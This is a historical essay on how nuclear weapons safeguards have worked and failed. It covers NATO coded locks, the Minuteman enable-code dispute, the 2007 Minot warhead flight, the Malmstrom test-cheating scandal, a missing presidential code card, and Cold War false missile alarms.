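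When Kennedy took office, he largely stopped sending weapons for allied forces. In April 1962 he allowed shipments to resume and ordered urgent work on the locks. At the *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962), Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, told members that about 1,000 more warheads were going to Europe, for a total of nearly 1,600 by July, and that the locks would come later. A committee staff member asked whether the government would publicise its custody arrangements for aircraft on alert. Officials replied that they had done so in general terms, and that more detail would be undesirable at least until the locks had made American custody "more effective". They evidently knew that custody was weaker than the public description implied.

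Later that month Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, described four purposes for a lock in a memorandum attached to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). A lock could stop a deranged individual, meet the legal and political requirements of American control, keep American or allied troops from using a weapon without permission in a crisis or in battle, or make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that had seized it. Each purpose was technically harder to achieve than the one before. Wiesner thought the existing equipment left "something to be desired" but would probably be decisive against a deranged individual and would certainly deter unauthorised use by troops.

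He offered five programmes. The smallest covered the Jupiters and the allied aircraft normally on alert. The largest, at about $23 million, covered every nuclear weapon under NATO commands, including those for American forces. Kennedy chose the largest on 6 June 1962, in National Security Action Memorandum 160 (NSAM 160). The following March, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the work priority over nearly everything else.

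When Lemnitzer met the committee that September, he objected that locks might leave American troops "disarmed in effect". He argued that communications would be "tenuous" in a nuclear war, and that if an explosion destroyed the headquarters that held the codes, American units could be left with weapons they couldn't use. He accepted locks to prevent misuse by other nationals, but wanted the government to move carefully, if at all, in locking weapons that only Americans could reach.

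Wiesner answered that a code could travel wherever an order to fire could, so any unit able to receive the order could also receive the code. The lock would therefore disable only units that had received no order, which was its purpose. This answer was incomplete because Eisenhower's advance permissions to commanders were still in force. A code held in Washington would have been an obstacle for a commander who had such permission but was cut off from the president. The dispute between the Chiefs and supporters of central control was therefore partly about predelegation.

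More surprisingly, Holifield sided with Lemnitzer. He complained that the administration had gone further than his committee expected by including weapons "completely in our own hands", where a lock might cause delay and was "not necessary at all". This is hard to reconcile with the recommendation to put locks on all weapons in NATO Europe, but it fits the committee's concern during its tour about unreliable allies. Wiesner, by contrast, included American troops in his list of dangers.

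Wiesner also noted that any level of command could hold the combinations. If necessary, officials could give the combination to the American custodian in the field, and the weapons would "revert to the state of readiness and control that exists today". Wiesner meant this to reassure people who feared delay, but it also means that a working, tested lock can add almost nothing if the combination is kept beside the weapon. NSAM 160 did not settle who would hold the combinations, and in November 1963 Kennedy (1963) was still asking for a summary of the procedures for the devices.

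The locks didn't settle the legal question either. Pender had doubted that they would, since a lock doesn't keep anyone from getting hold of a weapon, and Wiesner left the law out of his review. Three months after NSAM 160, Holifield was still warning Lemnitzer against an "illegal fiction", though he acknowledged that a recent inspection had found much better security, with more care in choosing and training the American custodians. The original rule that allies must not possess the weapons had not been restored in practice, but better guards and coded locks had begun to protect against the danger that made the rule important.

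### Eight zeros

Minuteman missiles were in American silos under American crews, so the committee's worries about allies did not apply to them. A crew had to enable, or electronically unlock, a Minuteman before it would accept a launch command. The best-known account of how crews did this comes from Blair, the former launch officer, who served on Minuteman from 1972 to 1974 (Jacobson 2018, *Q&A*) and later wrote a highly classified study of nuclear command for Congress.

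Blair (2004), in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, described a conversation with Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson. McNamara said he had personally made sure that the Minuteman force received locks, which he considered essential. Blair told him that the locks had been installed but "everyone knew the combination", because the Strategic Air Command had set them all to 00000000. McNamara said he was "absolutely shocked and outraged" and asked who had authorised it.

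By Blair's account, the launch checklist told crews to check that nobody had accidentally dialled in any other digit. If so, the crews did carry out a check, but its purpose was to ensure that the lock would not block a launch. Blair believed that SAC worried much less about an unauthorised launch than about a safeguard interfering with a real order. He cited no document for this motive, though it is close to what Lemnitzer told the Joint Committee about locks on American weapons.

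The story spread widely in the press in 2013, and the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether it was true. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reported the Pentagon's reply that "a code consisting of eight zeroes has never been used to enable" a Minuteman. Commonplace Facts (2020), a popular history site, gives more of the reply, in which the Air Force told Congress that a launch took two "separate and distinct processes", first unlocking the missile and then commanding it to launch from two control centres, with codes that were not stored in the centres.

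Blair (2015) answered by citing the Air Force's own technical manuals. In the unclassified Minuteman manual, as revised in June 1973, the code switches on the enable panel were to be set at 00000000 "under normal conditions", as an illustration showed. To enable the missiles in a launch, a crew member turned a separate switch, and the checklist had no step for entering a code first. The March 1978 manual described a new panel, and its checklist required the crew to insert an "unlock code" before turning the switch. Blair found no earlier mention of unlock codes in the series, which went back to 1962.

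The two manuals are good evidence that the procedure changed between 1973 and 1978, and that crews at the earlier date did not need to enter anything. They don't quite establish that eight zeros was the code. The phrase "under normal conditions" could refer only to peacetime. Blair said that the switches stayed at zero during a launch too, and that thousands of former crew members could confirm it, but he based this claim on memory and the missing checklist step. The passages he quoted also don't include the instruction to double-check the zeros.

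Both sides may be telling the truth. According to the 1973 manual, turning the switch made a "secure code" available to the equipment that sent the enable command. Perhaps that code was stored inside the panel, and the zeros were only a neutral setting on the dials. If so, the Air Force would be right that eight zeros had never enabled a missile, and Blair would be right that his crew always left the dials at zero and could enable the missiles without outside help. The public evidence doesn't show whether the equipment worked this way.

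A passage Blair quoted from SAC's official history for 1977 makes the question of the code's digits much less important. It describes a plan to end the "independent launch capability" of the launch control centre (LCC) by "removing the launch enable code from the LCC". The code must have been there to be removed, so until 1977 the crews had everything they needed to unlock their missiles, whatever the digits were. The Air Force's statement that the codes were not kept in the centres may be correct for the later system, but for the years before 1977 it conflicts with SAC's own history.

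Launching a missile took more than dialling eight zeros, although some retellings suggest otherwise. HuffPost, drawing on the National Museum of the US Air Force, pointed out that the crews' safes, authenticated orders and paired keys were also barriers. Blair overstated the code's novelty when he called the 1977 code the first "technical obstacle" to an unauthorised launch, because the distance between the keys was already an obstacle to a lone officer. The missiles had lacked an obstacle to crews who agreed among themselves to launch, and a code that those crews already had could not provide one.

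### What had anyone ordered for Minuteman?

Whether this was erosion depends on what the enable code was for. NSAM 160, Kennedy's order of June 1962, covered weapons held by NATO commands. It did not mention Minuteman, which entered service in the United States that autumn. Nextgov's report, like much of the coverage, still traced the story to Kennedy's order and to Blair's charge that the Air Force had violated its spirit.

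More than a year later, civilian leaders had still not decided whether Minuteman should have PALs. *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), a Department of Defense memorandum dated 10 August, postponed the decision until officials had considered a feasibility report. It is unclear what they decided afterwards. The evidence that they ordered locks is McNamara's recollection, about forty years later, that he had seen to it himself. He was in a position to know, but he was also recalling a period when he had pressed hard for locks on other weapons.

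McNamara was wrong to believe that crews could not launch without a code from above, whether or not he had ordered a lock to prevent it. If he did order one, SAC quietly disabled it, as Blair charged. But if no such order followed the feasibility report, the enable step may never have been meant as a lock against the crews. Its stated function in the 1973 manual is to prepare the missile to recognise a launch command, and requiring two deliberate commands gives better protection against a stray signal even when the crew can send both. Without such an order, SAC disabled nothing, and the failure was that McNamara believed in a safeguard his department had never required.

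### Sleeping crews and a working lock

SAC removed the code from the launch centres under a programme called Rivet Save. According to Blair, the programme began as a way to save money. SAC wanted fewer missile crews, which meant each crew would go on alert more often. To make this bearable, the Air Force decided to let one officer sleep while the other stayed on duty.

This conflicted with the two-person rule, since a sleeping officer can't detect a mistake or a forbidden act. Blair wrote that crews had been sleeping on duty "all along", in blatant violation of the rule, and that the Air Force had knowingly ignored it. His evidence is his own experience. The paperwork would not have shown this skipped step, since both officers would still have signed in for the shift.

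Before SAC could let one officer sleep, it had to consider what the other might do alone. According to SAC's history, it would address this by removing the enable code from the launch centres and installing a new panel that could unlock the missiles only with a code from outside. That code would arrive in the same message that ordered the launch, so neither a lone officer nor two acting together would have it beforehand.

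Minuteman thus got a code that its crews did not hold, because SAC wanted to relax the rule requiring two alert people. The unofficial practice of letting one officer sleep had presumably carried the same risk for years, since the other was awake in the room with the enable code. But while the rule formally stood, nobody had to analyse what would happen with only one person alert. SAC's proposal to change it made the problem official, so somebody had to solve it.

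In 2004 Blair had given a different account of the change. After leaving the Air Force in 1974, he wrote to it, and later worked through contacts in Congress, to argue that terrorists might take over a launch centre. In 1977 he and Garry Brewer published an article calling for the locks to be activated, and he added that they "were activated in 1977", which suggests that his campaign played a part. The SAC history he quoted in 2015 gives sleeping crews as the reason, which is enough to explain the change, though the campaign may have helped.

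The new code only partly replaced the second officer. It protects against a crew acting together without an order, which the two-person rule never could. But it does nothing about honest mistakes, such as misreading a message or mishandling equipment, which a second person who is awake might catch. It also shifted trust up the chain of command, since a launch now depended less on the crews' restraint and more on whoever held the codes and could send a valid message.

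### Who knew, and how it came out

Many people knew about both arrangements. In Europe, Norstad's headquarters had issued the alert orders, and American custodians and allied crews worked under them every day. Every Minuteman crew worked at the enable panel. The people who didn't know were mostly those who had to assure others that the safeguards worked.

The State Department negotiated the agreements under which allies accepted American custody, and it had helped assure the Soviet Union that this custody was exclusive. Yet in a memorandum of 28 February 1961, it acknowledged that until very recently the Pentagon had given it no details of how custody worked. The department had tried to find out in the summer of 1960, but the official who set off to look at typical sites got no further than Paris because Norstad objected to Americans inspecting NATO bases on their own. The Pentagon sent copies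 of its technical agreements with the allies only at the end of January 1961, after the Joint Committee's members had gone to see the arrangements themselves.

The memorandum concluded that once warheads were on missiles, it was "virtually impossible" to judge a custody arrangement without seeing it. The department would have real civilian control only if it sent people to visit the bases periodically, rather than just reading the agreements. Without visits, it would be unwise to assume "no erosion of the guidelines", because the military would keep pressing for small changes to improve readiness.

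That is roughly what had already happened, and a visit to Europe by Holifield's group exposed it. The group returned in December 1960, and within eighteen months Kennedy had ordered locks for every weapon under NATO commands. The *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons*, a Pentagon document with no obvious reason to favor Congress, judged that the Defense Department had won its battle for custody but was soon to lose "the war for control", and that the committee's report might have been decisive.

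The Minuteman arrangement lasted longer and was revealed by accident. SAC corrected it in 1977 for its own reasons, and the public learned of it decades later because a former launch officer described it and then found the manuals. In 2014 Congress asked the Air Force, which ran the missiles, and received an answer about eight zeros. By Blair's account, the reply described the system requiring an outside code as the procedure of the 1970s and later, and omitted that SAC had introduced it in 1977.

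## What happens to checks that people perform every day?

Generals and senior officials decided how custody worked in Europe and who held the Minuteman enable code. Other safeguards depend on sergeants, lieutenants and White House aides, who repeat a step every day or every month and almost never find anything wrong. Official investigators have reconstructed in detail how such checks failed in two cases, the accidental flight of six nuclear warheads out of Minot Air Force Base in 2007 and the cheating among missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base that became public in 2014. There is less evidence for the story that President Clinton's authentication card went missing for months.

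### The flight from Minot

In 2007 the Air Force was gathering its Advanced Cruise Missiles at Barksdale, in Louisiana, before eliminating them. Technicians at Minot, in North Dakota, replaced the nuclear warheads with inert payloads. B-52 bombers then flew the missiles south, with six on a pylon under each wing. On 30 August one bomber took off with nuclear warheads still in all six missiles on one pylon.

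A cruise missile looks the same from the outside with or without a warhead, so someone has to shine a torch through a small window and read the label inside. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), by a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, lists four groups that each had to verify the payload before take-off. Raaberg's *Commander Directed Report of Investigation Concerning an Unauthorized Transfer of Nuclear Warheads* (2007) describes a further check by the controllers who authorised weapons to move. Raaberg, a major general, led the Air Force's investigation and interviewed more than 70 witnesses.

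| Who had to check | What the procedure required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Crew opening the storage shelter | Verify every missile inside before any other work, which takes about 45 minutes | Had the pylon out of the shelter within about 22 minutes |
| Tow crew | Verify the payload before hooking up the trailer | Hooked up without verifying it |
| Munitions controllers | Look up each pylon's status before allowing it to move | Gave permission without looking |
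| Crew chief at the aircraft | Verify the payload before accepting the pylons | Did not follow the procedure |
| The bomber's radar navigator | Check all 12 missiles | Checked one, on the pylon with inert payloads |

The two investigations differ slightly about the checks at the aircraft. Raaberg doesn't mention the crew chief's duty and notes that the manuals never required the crew that attached the missiles to look at the payload. That crew did confirm that each missile was set to "safe".

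At the shelter, the sergeant in charge said he had told two colleagues to check the pylon, numbered G2203. One of them, who was new to the job and thought his role was to open the doors, denied it. A tow driver saw nobody with a torch. The pylon also lacked the two paper signs, reading "TAC FERRY PACKAGE", that marked the other pylon as ready to fly, and nobody on the team remarked on this.

The best chance to stop the move was a phone call in which the woman who ran the maintenance bay told the deputy head of the handling section that G2203 had never been through her shop. The deputy rang the leader of the tow team, who said that he was looking at the wrong schedule and that G2203 was on the whiteboard. The deputy looked at another schedule and the whiteboard, was satisfied, and never called her back. Raaberg had no doubt that she would have stopped the operation if he had called back.

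The bomber stood at Minot overnight without the extra guards required for nuclear weapons on a flight line, as a general conceded at the hearing recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008). An Air Force spokesman nevertheless insisted that the weapons had always been secure. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* reports that the missiles sat unnoticed for another nine hours after the bomber landed at Barksdale. A ground crew there followed the procedure that evening and found the warheads, which had been out of their shelter for about 36 hours without anyone missing them. The aircrew could not have armed or launched the missiles, but in an emergency they could have dropped them, believing that they were inert.

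### Two schedules

The handlers fetched the wrong pylon because Minot's munitions squadron had two schedules. Officers signed a printed schedule each week, but Raaberg found that everyone, including the squadron commander, worked from slides that a very junior airman prepared for meetings.

In mid-August a supervisor replaced pylon G2203 with G2358 because some of its parts would expire sooner. Schedulers updated the detailed job list but not the slides. The maintenance crew therefore prepared G2358, but the handlers still planned to move G2203. The operations officer approved the next week's schedule by signing a cover page without reviewing the whole document.

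Raaberg's report is inconsistent about the final printed schedule. In one passage the schedule lists the correct pylon, but according to the summary, the mistake had spread from the slides to the wing's approved schedule. If the summary is right, following the official schedule would not have prevented the error, and someone would have had to look at the missiles to catch it.

### Had they forgotten why?

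Some of the people at Minot had never learned to do the check. The supervisor of the munitions controllers admitted he hadn't trained them to look up a pylon's status. The radar navigator, who belonged to a Barksdale squadron, said crews learned to check only a sample of the missiles. Raaberg found that instructors at the B-52 school expected squadrons to teach nuclear procedures, while the squadrons assumed that new crews had already learned to inspect weapons. The crew that flew the warheads had never touched a real cruise missile of either type the bomber carried.

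Others knew about the check but thought it was unnecessary. One tow driver admitted skipping the required inspection because he was sure his pylon was ready for the ferry flight. He was right, because he was towing the pylon that had been prepared correctly. People keep skipping checks like this because they are nearly always right. They skipped these checks because they already believed the missiles were inert, which was the belief the checks were meant to test.

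Workload and deference also contributed. Hooking up a trailer during the inspection saved time, and supervisors rushed the last planning meeting to finish before a power cut. The deputy who took the warning call relied on a colleague and a whiteboard rather than on the person best placed to know.

The Defense Science Board found that many of these shortcuts had developed over years. Handlers once marked an inert pylon with placards on several sides and orange cones around it, but those at Minot had come to use only a sheet of paper. Some crews didn't think the word "verify" on their checklists required them to look. The Air Force had also stopped requiring each group taking over bomber weapons to sign for them by serial number, reportedly because these weapons moved only around the base for exercises. It still required signatures for missile warheads, which travel to silos off the base. Matching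 a serial number forces a person to look at the weapon, so dropping this rule made it easier for each group to rely on the previous one.

The board blamed a long decline in attention to the nuclear mission. Bombers came off daily alert in 1991, and by 2007 their crews and weapons handlers typically estimated that nuclear work took up 5% to 20% of their time. In most headquarters, the most senior person who dealt mainly with nuclear weapons was now a colonel or a mid-level civil servant, rather than a general or a senior civilian as before. Crews had come to see moving the weapons as an exercise in taking some out, loading them, unloading them and putting them back. An experienced aircraft commander told the board that the nuclear mission was "all about procedures", whereas the conventional mission was about results.

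People who think a job is all procedure may still not follow the procedure, because if nobody expects to use the weapons, the time a check takes is more obvious than its benefit. In 1995, an earlier advisory committee warned the Pentagon that diluted attention at headquarters would affect the attitudes of commanders and crews as people with Cold War experience left.

### An isolated incident?

Presenting the Air Force's findings in the *DoD Press Briefing with Maj. Gen. Newton from the Pentagon* (2007), Major General Richard Newton called the flight an isolated incident involving a limited number of airmen, but he also described an "erosion of adherence" to weapons-handling standards at both bases. Senator John Warner said at the hearing that the two conclusions seemed at odds. The evidence favours a wider problem. Raaberg testified at the same hearing that about 25 people had failed in some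 duty, and the Defense Science Board found similar confusion about the rules among other crews.

Since 1996 Minot's bomb wing had passed six inspections of its nuclear safety and security and failed one, in 2003. Raaberg found no warning trend in the inspection reports, but found that two weapons handlers had failed an unannounced test in June 2007 on how they entered a shelter and checked the missiles. One of them was the staff sergeant who did the same job on the day of the mistake.

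Most inspections were announced, and Raaberg wrote that units prepared their best team to meet the inspectors and kept the others out of sight. Larry Welch, the retired general who chaired the board's task force, told senators that the inspections' scope had shrunk until they no longer really demonstrated readiness, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*.

Later reviews agreed that focus had been lost but not about how much harm this had done. The U.S. Air Force's *Blue Ribbon Review* (2008) concluded that nuclear safety and security were sound but needed strengthening. The Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Management, led by former defence secretary James Schlesinger, found a "serious erosion" of expertise and discipline. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Minot Investigations* objected that Schlesinger's group had strayed from fixing how weapons were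 handled to promoting them. This is a fair caution, because a finding of neglect helps people who want more support for nuclear forces. But the missing signatures and paper signs are evidence of lax handling, regardless of the weapons' value.

### Perfect scores at Malmstrom

Missile launch officers take monthly proficiency tests. The tests are a check on the officers as a safeguard, since an officer who doesn't know the procedures can't be relied on to catch a partner's mistake.

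In 2013 investigators looking into drug use found test answers on the phones of missile officers at Malmstrom, in Montana. According to the Department of Defense's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014), officers had apparently shared answers from as early as November 2011 until November 2013, and one message included a photograph of a classified answer. Four officers, the "librarians" in PBS's report, were at the centre of the exchange.

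The number of officers under investigation rose from 92 in January 2014 to 100 by late March. Criminal investigators kept nine of the cases and could pursue charges of mishandling classified information in most of them. Allegations against another nine officers were unsubstantiated. The remaining 82 faced discipline, according to PBS. *Cheating at Malmstrom* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2014) reported that the base had roughly 190 launch officers, so more than four in ten faced discipline.

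In an earlier count, the inquiry under Lieutenant General Holmes substantiated 79 of 88 cases. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* reports that 71 officers had sent or received test material, three had asked for it without getting any, and five had known about the cheating and said nothing.

The pass mark was 90%, but officers felt they had to score 100% every time. Deborah Lee James, the Secretary of the Air Force, said that commanders had in some cases used the scores as the only basis for promotion. When commanders used a pass-fail test to rank officers who had all passed, one wrong answer could damage a career, and an officer who honestly scored 95% looked worse than one who had been given the answers. Instructors could no longer tell whether a perfect score came from knowledge or shared answers, so they couldn't rely on the scores to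 find out what the crews didn't know.

Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who commanded the missile and bomber forces, said that none of the officers had needed the answers to pass. That may well be true, but the old scores can't confirm it because the officers had been cheating. Strategic Command ordered the entire missile force to take a new test in January 2014.

Wilson also said there was no evidence of cheating at the other missile bases. When a reporter asked whether Holmes had questioned individual officers there about cheating, Wilson replied that Holmes had put specific questions to focus groups and that every crew member had been asked to report anything that might disqualify them. This is weak reassurance, because five officers at Malmstrom had kept quiet about cheating they knew of. Newstalk KGVO's *Nuke Test Cheating Linked to Flawed Leadership* also quotes the investigation's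 view that the scandal might not have surfaced without the drug inquiry.

Everyone at Malmstrom knew the test was meant to measure competence, but officers put their careers first. Their commanders were also using it to rank people, which defeated its original purpose. The investigators found no commander who had known about the specific cheating, but the Observer-Reporter quotes their finding that leaders pressed for high scores "while tacitly condoning" some bending of the rules.

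### The president's missing card

In *Did President Clinton or One of His Aides Lose the Nuclear Codes?*, Shelton, the former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, describes a check that failed because of politeness. A Pentagon official had to visit the White House every 30 days to look at the codes on the president's authentication card. Every four months the official replaced them with a new set.

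Around 2000, by Shelton's account, an aide told the official who came to check the codes that Clinton had them and took them very seriously, but was in an urgent meeting. The official was unhappy but agreed to wait until the next month's check, when a different official came and was told much the same thing. When the codes were due to be replaced, the aide admitted he didn't know where the old ones were. They had been missing for months. The Pentagon issued new ones within minutes.

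The officials knew why they were visiting but were reluctant to interrupt a president. Sending different people each month also made it harder for any of them to notice that the excuse was becoming a habit. The exchange exposed the loss because it required an aide to hand over the card.

Shelton was in a position to know about the Pentagon's response, but he learned of the White House conversations from others, and he doesn't name the aide or the officials. In *Always in the Last Place You Look…*, Farley quotes the journalist Tom Ricks's complaint that Shelton doesn't really explain what happened or who knew.

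Robert Patterson, a military aide who carried the nuclear satchel, gives a different account, which Turley (2010) summarises in *Don't Ask, Don't Tell*. Patterson says he asked Clinton for the card on the morning after the Lewinsky scandal broke, in January 1998, so that he could exchange it, and that Clinton eventually admitted losing it months earlier. Shelton believes that Clinton never had the missing codes and that Clinton assumed the aide had them. Shelton says he and Patterson may be describing the same incident, but their accounts differ on the date and on who was at fault.

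Two men with relevant jobs say that the codes went missing under Clinton, which makes some such loss fairly likely. The claim that the monthly check failed repeatedly rests mainly on Shelton's account. No official seems to have publicly confirmed either version, and Knight-Boyle still wrote in 2025 that Clinton had "reportedly" lost his codes. A president can certainly be separated from the card. After the 1981 attempt on Reagan's life, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the card in a pocket, and the FBI recovered it from the rubbish.

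Shelton claims that the United States could not have launched a strike without the president's codes. Arms Control Wonk (2010) responded that the authority to launch is different from the ability to launch. The card with the codes does not unlock any weapons, so losing it would only have made a genuine order harder to authenticate.

### Have the repairs lasted?

Shelton says the Pentagon changed the White House check after the loss. If the president is busy, the official must now wait until he can see the codes, with no exceptions. The new rule addresses the reason the check failed, but it still requires a fairly junior person to insist on seeing the codes. There is no public evidence of how well officials have followed the rule.

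The reviews after Minot produced 132 recommendations. Raaberg wanted the Air Force to store live and inert missiles separately, use a single schedule, and test every missile for radiation as it left the storage area. The Defense Science Board wanted crews to sign for bomber weapons by serial number again. The Air Force tightened its rules on storing, tracking and labelling weapons. Its civilian secretary and its chief of staff resigned in June 2008, after Minot and other incidents. According to The Black Vault, the Air Force then created Global Strike Command to bring its nuclear bombers and missiles together.

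Three and a half years after the flight, another Defense Science Board review found progress but also serious remaining problems. Kristensen reports in *Defense Science Board* that the review recommended fewer inspections of bomber and missile units. Inspectors had missed a lot at Minot, but more inspections don't help much if units spend their time preparing to look good for each one.

Air Force records from the same period show that violations continued. Blair, the former launch officer, cites a list of nearly 1,500 "Dull Sword" incidents between 2009 and 2013, obtained through a freedom of information request. The term covers the less serious incidents involving nuclear weapons. The list includes equipment failures and breaches of safety rules, some of them intentional. Blair doesn't say how many were intentional, and a high total can also mean that people were reporting problems properly.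 Still, the intentional breaches suggest that some people continued to break rules knowingly, as crews had when they slept on duty before 1977.

The Malmstrom scandal is harder to explain as neglect. In 2008 the Defense Science Board praised the missile force for staying focused on its nuclear mission and called for a "no defects" culture across the nuclear forces. Six years later, Wilson blamed the cheating partly on commanders who demanded zero defects and tried to eliminate all human error. He called this unrealistic, since the missile force relies on redundancy and teamwork to catch mistakes. The board's advice may not have caused the pressure, which James said had been years in the making. But if demanding perfection gives people a reason to hide the mistakes a check would find, it is a poor remedy for skipped checks.

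After Malmstrom, the Air Force promised to put less weight on classroom scores and more on how crews performed in the field. It surveyed nearly 2,000 people and drew up almost 400 proposed changes, some from junior airmen. The wing commander resigned and nine other leaders lost their posts. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015) reports that Defence Secretary Chuck Hagel also commissioned internal and external reviews of the nuclear forces, and chose Welch to help lead the external one.

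Evidence from the following decade is sparse. In *Air Force fires commander at Montana nuclear missile base after investigation*, White (2024) reports that the Air Force dismissed the head of Malmstrom's maintenance group, citing a "loss of trust and confidence". One dismissal can't show whether the reforms have failed, and it might even be a sign that supervision works. The absence of another public scandal on the scale of Minot or Malmstrom doesn't prove much either, since Minot's inspection record looked respectable until the warheads were found in Louisiana.

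## When people stopped false alarms, were the procedures working?

The checks at Minot and Malmstrom failed without anyone noticing, but people who argue for keeping a human in the loop usually cite cases where human checks seem to have worked. Several times between 1979 and 1983, American or Soviet warning systems gave false warnings of nuclear attack, and the officers on duty recognised the mistake. Sometimes they compared the warning with independent evidence, as the system's designers had intended. At other times an officer held back when the rules called for action, or had little to rely on except his own sense of what was plausible. Only the cases where officers made the intended comparison are good evidence that a safeguard worked as designed.

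### Test data on a live display

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado and in the Pentagon's war room showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Procedure required duty officers to start alerting forces while they verified the warning. At least ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that Minuteman launch crews also received a preliminary warning.

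Meanwhile, officers checked the sensors. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars, which were working normally, had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, gave President Carter the timings in a memorandum included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). Within a minute, officers at the Strategic Air Command (SAC) and the Pentagon had noticed anomalies that ruled out a real mass attack. In less than six minutes, senior officers dismissed the warning in a telephone call known as a "threat assessment conference". They saw no need for a "missile attack conference", which would have brought in the president.

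The officers could do this because they had more than one source of information. In the Senate investigation *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) call comparing satellite data with radar data a "fundamental and critical design feature". The satellites and the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles sent their data straight to SAC and the Pentagon as well as to NORAD. The other radars reported only to NORAD, so officers elsewhere had less to compare when a warning showed missiles coming from Soviet territory.

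Brown told Carter that "the systems worked as designed". That fairly describes the six minutes, but the alarm happened because another safeguard was missing. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live display. NORAD's commander could not say whether a person, a computer or both had caused the error. NORAD officials had requested a separate computer for such tests, but the request failed for lack of funds.

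Robert Gates, a later director of the CIA, tells a more frightening story in his memoirs, in which a 3 a.m. call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, with news of a Soviet attack. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning Carter when another call cancelled the alarm. The Archive links this story to the 9 November alarm, but Forden puts that alarm shortly before 9 a.m. A 3 a.m. call would better fit the alarm of 3 June 1980, so Gates may have combined two events.

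### Twos among the zeros

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC's officers phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC still sent its alert bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, because the duty officer was instructed to do this on any indication of an attack. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Twelve minutes after the first false report, the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 missiles.

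The fault was in the messages that NORAD sent constantly to show that its lines to the other command posts were open. They had the same format as an attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. A failed 46-cent chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), NORAD's own display received its data by a different route and never showed the false numbers. Nobody at NORAD could therefore see the numbers that the other command posts were receiving.

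Hart and Goldwater found that officers had reason to disbelieve the warning because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not fit any pattern a real attack would produce, and the command posts were receiving different numbers. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told Carter that the right people had recognised the error within two or three minutes.

The reaction took much longer to stop. The Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference partly to make sure everybody knew there was no threat. But under standard procedure, convening one also started takeoff preparations for the Pacific Command's airborne command post. The plane took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no attack. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display.

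The designed cross-check worked again, but only after SAC had begun to respond. Hart and Goldwater thought that starting the engines was prudent, since bombers would have only minutes to escape and their crews could easily shut the engines down. Even so, SAC changed its rule so that, under most conditions, its duty officer had to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers. The command posts also began keeping a telephone line permanently open so that officers could overrule a false display, according to a White House fact sheet published by the National Security Archive.

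NORAD's first technical repair was a program to catch the error, but the program missed it on 6 June, while NORAD was running the same equipment to reproduce the fault. False missile warnings appeared at SAC and the Pentagon, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to starting a nuclear war. The GAO, Congress's auditor, testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two judgements are compatible if the GAO meant aircraft taking off rather than missiles being fired. Nobody in these incidents prepared to fire anything, and no conference reached the president.

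### The call a duty officer didn't make

An incident on 3 October 1979 is harder to classify. At four in the morning the Pentagon's war room phoned William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant. A radar on the West Coast had reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land in the sea about 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom wrote to Brzezinski that day that the duty officer "technically" should have started a higher-level call to bring in Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs (Odom, 1979, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*). The officer considered it but held off because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

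The object was a rocket body about to fall out of orbit. The duty officer had departed from the procedure, but he did so by comparing sensors, as the system's designers meant officers to do. He also took a risk, since by Odom's estimate only four or five minutes remained, and a wrong guess would have used up some of them. Making the call might not have helped, though. Odom wrote that he could have put the president on the line at once, but only with data too uncertain for a confident decision. That autumn he argued for dropping launch under attack from the war plan because warning systems were, as the National Security Archive (2019) quotes him, "just not good enough".

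### Petrov's ten minutes

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding the bunker near Moscow that monitored the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The system reported a missile launch from Malmstrom, in Montana, and then four more. Petrov had ten minutes to decide whether the attack was real, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), and he decided it was a false alarm.

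*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reports that Petrov's centre was responsible for validating satellite warnings before they went to the main early-warning command. The procedure therefore allowed for his judgement but gave him very little information to base it on. *No Hollywood ending for the man who saved the world*, in the South China Morning Post, reports that more than 30 computer checks confirmed the attack. If those checks all used data from the same satellite, they could not have shown that it had detected sunlight rather than rocket flames.

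Petrov later said that he had also relied on the ground radars, which showed nothing. But the radars would probably have shown nothing during his ten minutes even if the attack had been real. According to the figures in Forden and colleagues' article, the radars could give at most 15 minutes' warning and the satellites about 30, so a missile would have been roughly halfway to its target before any radar could detect it.

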